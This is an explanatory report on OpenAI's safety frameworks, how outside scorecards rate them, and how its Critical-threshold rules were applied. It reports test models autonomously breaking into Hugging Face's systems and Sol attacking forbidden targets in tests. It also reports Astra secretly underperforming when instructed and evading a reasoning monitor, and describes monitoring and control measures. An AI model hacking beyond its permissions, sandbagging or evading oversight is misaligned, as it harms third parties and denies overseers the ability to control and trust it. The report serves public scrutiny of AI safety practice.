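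Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a demanding standard. A company that copied the best provision from every rival would still score only 51%. They judged only what companies had written, so a company could get credit for a threshold it had set far too high.

The most recent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence on 37 indicators collected up to 3 June. OpenAI came second with a C, down from C+ in the previous edition. Its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so the drop is weak evidence of any decline. OpenAI earned a B- for sharing information and a C+ for its safety framework. Its D+ for plans to control future AI that could match or exceed human abilities was the highest grade any company received in that category.

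The index also lists how far companies have carried out their Seoul frameworks. OpenAI's label is "implementation in progress", while Anthropic's and Meta's are "substantially implemented". Anthropic's label comes from its own survey answer, and the institute could not independently verify companies' claims, so the labels are a poor basis for ranking the companies.

The panel's views also affect the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its worries. A panel less worried about losing control of AI might have given OpenAI a higher grade.

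### Why 83% and 33% can both be right

| Scorecard | What it measures | OpenAI's result | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence of meeting the White House commitments | 83.3%, first of 16 | Average about 53% |
| The Midas Project | Whether signatories met the Seoul Commitments | B- or lower | Best B-; six got an F |
| Stelling and colleagues | How strong the written safety framework is | 33%, second of 12 | Range 8% to 34% |
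| Future of Life Institute | Policies, disclosures and some conduct | C, second of nine | Best C+; three got an F |

The White House study gives a company credit for publishing enough to answer a question, while the SaferAI study scores how complete and firm the answer is. A published policy that covers a topic reasonably well but has important gaps could earn the full point in the first study and 50% in the second. Phrases like "we may consider" lower the SaferAI score further.

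A yes-or-no score can be generous. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both available points for rewarding people who report flaws, but Transformer criticised the company for leaving its models out of its reward scheme. Stein-Perlman told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of their White House commitments, but often weakly.

The rankings are more consistent than the scores. OpenAI came first or second in all three studies that published its position, usually close to Anthropic. This is a modest achievement because most of its competitors score badly.

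These scorecards show much less about whether OpenAI follows its own rules. The Future of Life Institute comes closest to measuring this, because its evidence includes lawsuits, reported incidents and tests of released models, but it relies mainly on what companies disclose. An Illinois law may narrow that gap. From January 2028, it will require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have met their legal duties on safety frameworks. The developers will have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report.

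## What happened when OpenAI's models reached its danger thresholds?

In 2026 OpenAI's models reached the Preparedness Framework's two highest levels for cybersecurity, first High and then Critical. By then the company had rewritten the rules it restated at Seoul.

### The rules before and after April 2025

Under the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was High or below. Work to make the model safer could continue at any score.

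The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no post-mitigation score. If a model reaches High, OpenAI needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, it needs such safeguards during development too, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

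OpenAI said that re-running capability tests on a safeguarded model was a flawed method and that it would assess each safeguard instead. It also dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no practical part in its work. OpenAI had promised in its Seoul update 11 months earlier not to release a model above Medium, and that promise no longer had a defined threshold.

The same people decide under both versions. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without its advice. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

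OpenAI loosened several other rules in 2025:

- It stopped tracking persuasion, and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics without High or Critical levels.
- If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other company's.
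- In 2023 it said independent outsiders would audit its test results. It now uses outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them and suitable testing is available.
- It gave less priority to safety drills, which it had recommended holding at least once a year.

One change made the rules stricter. In 2023, a model could reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects". Under the 2025 wording, it only has to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems", so the strictest rules apply sooner.

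The Seoul Commitments require OpenAI to explain changes publicly, and it largely did so in a list of 12 changes. It argued, for example, that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and often needed a society-wide response. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society had a part to play but didn't think this excused OpenAI. He pointed out that the old Critical level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI's list omits the weaker promise on audits and the new Critical wording for cybersecurity.

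*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique, praises the 2025 version for its more sensible structure and greater attention to misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. But it objects that OpenAI did not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the text "isn't much of a commitment". This omission mattered in all three cases that followed.

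### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of one phrase

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) quoted Sam Altman saying the model had reached High. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence of this but would apply the High safeguards anyway. The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, automated monitoring, and limiting advanced features to trusted users.

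Such measures mainly protect against dangerous customers. The framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI makes large-scale internal use of a model with High cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, according to a second Fortune report (2026). In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the watchdog listed the case under "Evading the rules".

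OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify its intention in the system card.

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's description of the risk, but the list of required safeguards beside it has no such condition. OpenAI's reading has a sensible purpose, since a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to escape its controls. But the framework already let OpenAI meet the requirement by using tests to show that a model lacked the autonomy to cause severe harm, whereas on OpenAI's reading the requirement did not apply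 at all.

The timing also weakens OpenAI's defence. OpenAI published the clarification that excused the model at the same time as the model itself, so outsiders had no chance to challenge the clarification before the release.

### Did the Hugging Face incident meet the Critical definition?

In July 2026, two OpenAI models being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity, and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

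A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks "of all severity levels" without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Critics thought the July incident probably met the Critical threshold. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, said this was the plain reading because the models had worked on their own over a weekend. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked whether OpenAI disputed the Critical label and whether it would have Critical safeguards in place before going further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the incident did not count as Critical,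 OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

Johnson also saw room for doubt, because "of all severity levels" might require a more serious kind of flaw than the models had exploited. An attack on one company is weak evidence about "many" critical systems. The incident fits the definition's other half more closely, but OpenAI has not defined how novel an attack must be or how well protected its target must be. A reasonable person could therefore apply the definition either way.

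OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. It later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it evidently had not given either July model that label.

The incident also reopened the February dispute. Johnson argued that the models had now clearly shown long-range autonomy, so OpenAI's own reading of the rule required safeguards against misalignment. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI could argue that a test is not "large-scale internal deployment", which is what the rule covers. It also said later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public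 products would have prevented the incident. Even if they would have, the models were dangerous in a setting without those safeguards.

### What OpenAI paused for Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the July incident. It had reached this conclusion the night before.

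OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describe what the company had slowed or stopped. Much of the slowdown involved reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results.

| Work affected | Why it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident | OpenAI restored a restricted way to run code "fairly quickly", then reviewed each kind of work |
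| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | The Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
| Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | The possible Critical rating | From 7 August until each kind of work met the rules; much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Higher safety and security requirements | Restarted on 28 August; OpenAI gave no start date for the pause |
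| Some smaller experimental training runs | The same requirements | Still on hold on 1 September |

The pause was partial, and smaller-scale training continued under tighter controls. Fortune (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if models' abilities advanced faster than safety work. Days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report.

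OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all work in which Astra used tools. Automated systems check for signs of trouble, and OpenAI aims to have staff alerted within 30 minutes. For the most serious kind of alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

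### The Critical rating and the release

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. OpenAI's experts then realised that this version of the browser lacked some normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In a separate test, it took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. The experts supervised for safety but gave Astra no ideas or direction.

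The outside evidence was more mixed. The security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have used these results to argue for a High rating, but it chose the stricter rating.

OpenAI argued that it had reduced the risk enough to release the model. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. Four private companies looked for serious jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. The standard version refuses advanced tasks such as writing code to demonstrate an attack, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work, and planned to extend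 it more widely to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

To check for misalignment, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting but forbidden targets nearby. Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a lack of observed failures did not establish that Astra would be reliable in other settings, partly because models can recognise when someone is testing them.

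The same document contains the strongest evidence against OpenAI's case. OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there. Researchers told both models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that saw only the reasoning caught Astra on fewer than 11% of the affected questions and Sol on nearly all of them. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly.

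These tests show what Astra can do when instructed, which is different from what it tends to do. When OpenAI told Astra to attack the forbidden targets, a monitor that could also see its actions caught every successful attack. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute did not test whether Astra did so, and it had too little time to complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

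### Astra under the 2023, 2025 and Seoul rules

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI would first have rated Astra without safeguards. OpenAI based its actual Critical rating mainly on Astra's ability to exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. The 2023 definition required that ability to extend to all software, and nobody has shown that Astra's does. Astra could still have reached Critical by devising and carrying out a novel attack, which was also part of the 2023 definition and remains in the current one.

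To release Astra, OpenAI would then have needed a post-mitigation score of Medium. In its tests, standard Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required code demonstrating an attack, and Astra with Daybreak Blue access completed 92%. The 2.4% rate fits a score of Medium for the public version. The 92% rate is too high for Medium, but OpenAI could count restricting access to trusted users as a safeguard, so the result depends on whether OpenAI trusts its own vetting. If a model reached Critical before safeguards, OpenAI would also have needed "dependable evidence" that the model would not start Critical-level tasks without instructions, and it would have decided for itself whether its tests were dependable.

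The 2025 framework required OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The framework listed safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. In August OpenAI described stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring, but it didn't publish a Critical standard that outsiders could compare them with. OpenAI could continue smaller-scale training if those measures served as the missing standard. Otherwise, it should have stopped all further development once Astra reached Critical.

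The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, so OpenAI had to add some in August even if it did not confirm the Critical rating until 1 September. Its leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release after advice from the Safety Advisory Group, which relied on an internal report. OpenAI has published only a summary of that report.

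Paragraph IV of the Seoul Commitments allows a company to continue developing or release a model past a threshold only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI publicly made that judgement for the release. It also restarted its largest training run only after introducing new safety requirements, which is consistent with the paragraph. To show a breach, a critic would have to show that OpenAI did not believe its own assessment, or that it continued training in August without making one, since a mistaken assessment alone would not be a breach.

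### The next version of the framework

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. It announced a rewrite on 18 August, when it already suspected that Astra was Critical, and confirmed the rating two weeks later, still using the 2025 version. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026.

OpenAI has said in general terms that it wants the new framework to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and release, and that it plans to involve outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the existing document dated from 2023. The timing is awkward because OpenAI began replacing its strictest rules just as they started to apply. But those rules contained no Critical safeguards, so they needed more work whatever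 OpenAI's motives.

In November the company published two pieces of that work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two days later, set out the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reported that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

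OpenAI has also proposed thresholds that all leading developers would share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing the next threshold. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model, where Astra did worse than Sol. OpenAI has not proposed an exact threshold or explained how a developer would pass the check.

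### When a broken promise can become a legal breach

The Seoul Commitments carry no penalties, but California and the European Union now require large AI developers to have safety frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish and follow a framework and bans misleading statements about compliance. Penalties could run into the millions of dollars, according to *OpenAI appears to have violated California's AI safety law*. The EU's requirement took effect in August 2025, and breaches of its AI Act can lead to fines.

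The Midas Project therefore presented its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex as an alleged violation of Californian law, which OpenAI denied. If OpenAI's reading of "in conjunction with" in its own framework is correct, the duty it was accused of breaching did not apply. The wording of a company's own framework can therefore affect its legal duties.

When it published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the document applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework, and that the Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI might therefore argue that some of its promises remain voluntary. To enforce the rule on halting development, a regulator would first have to establish whether that rule is voluntary.
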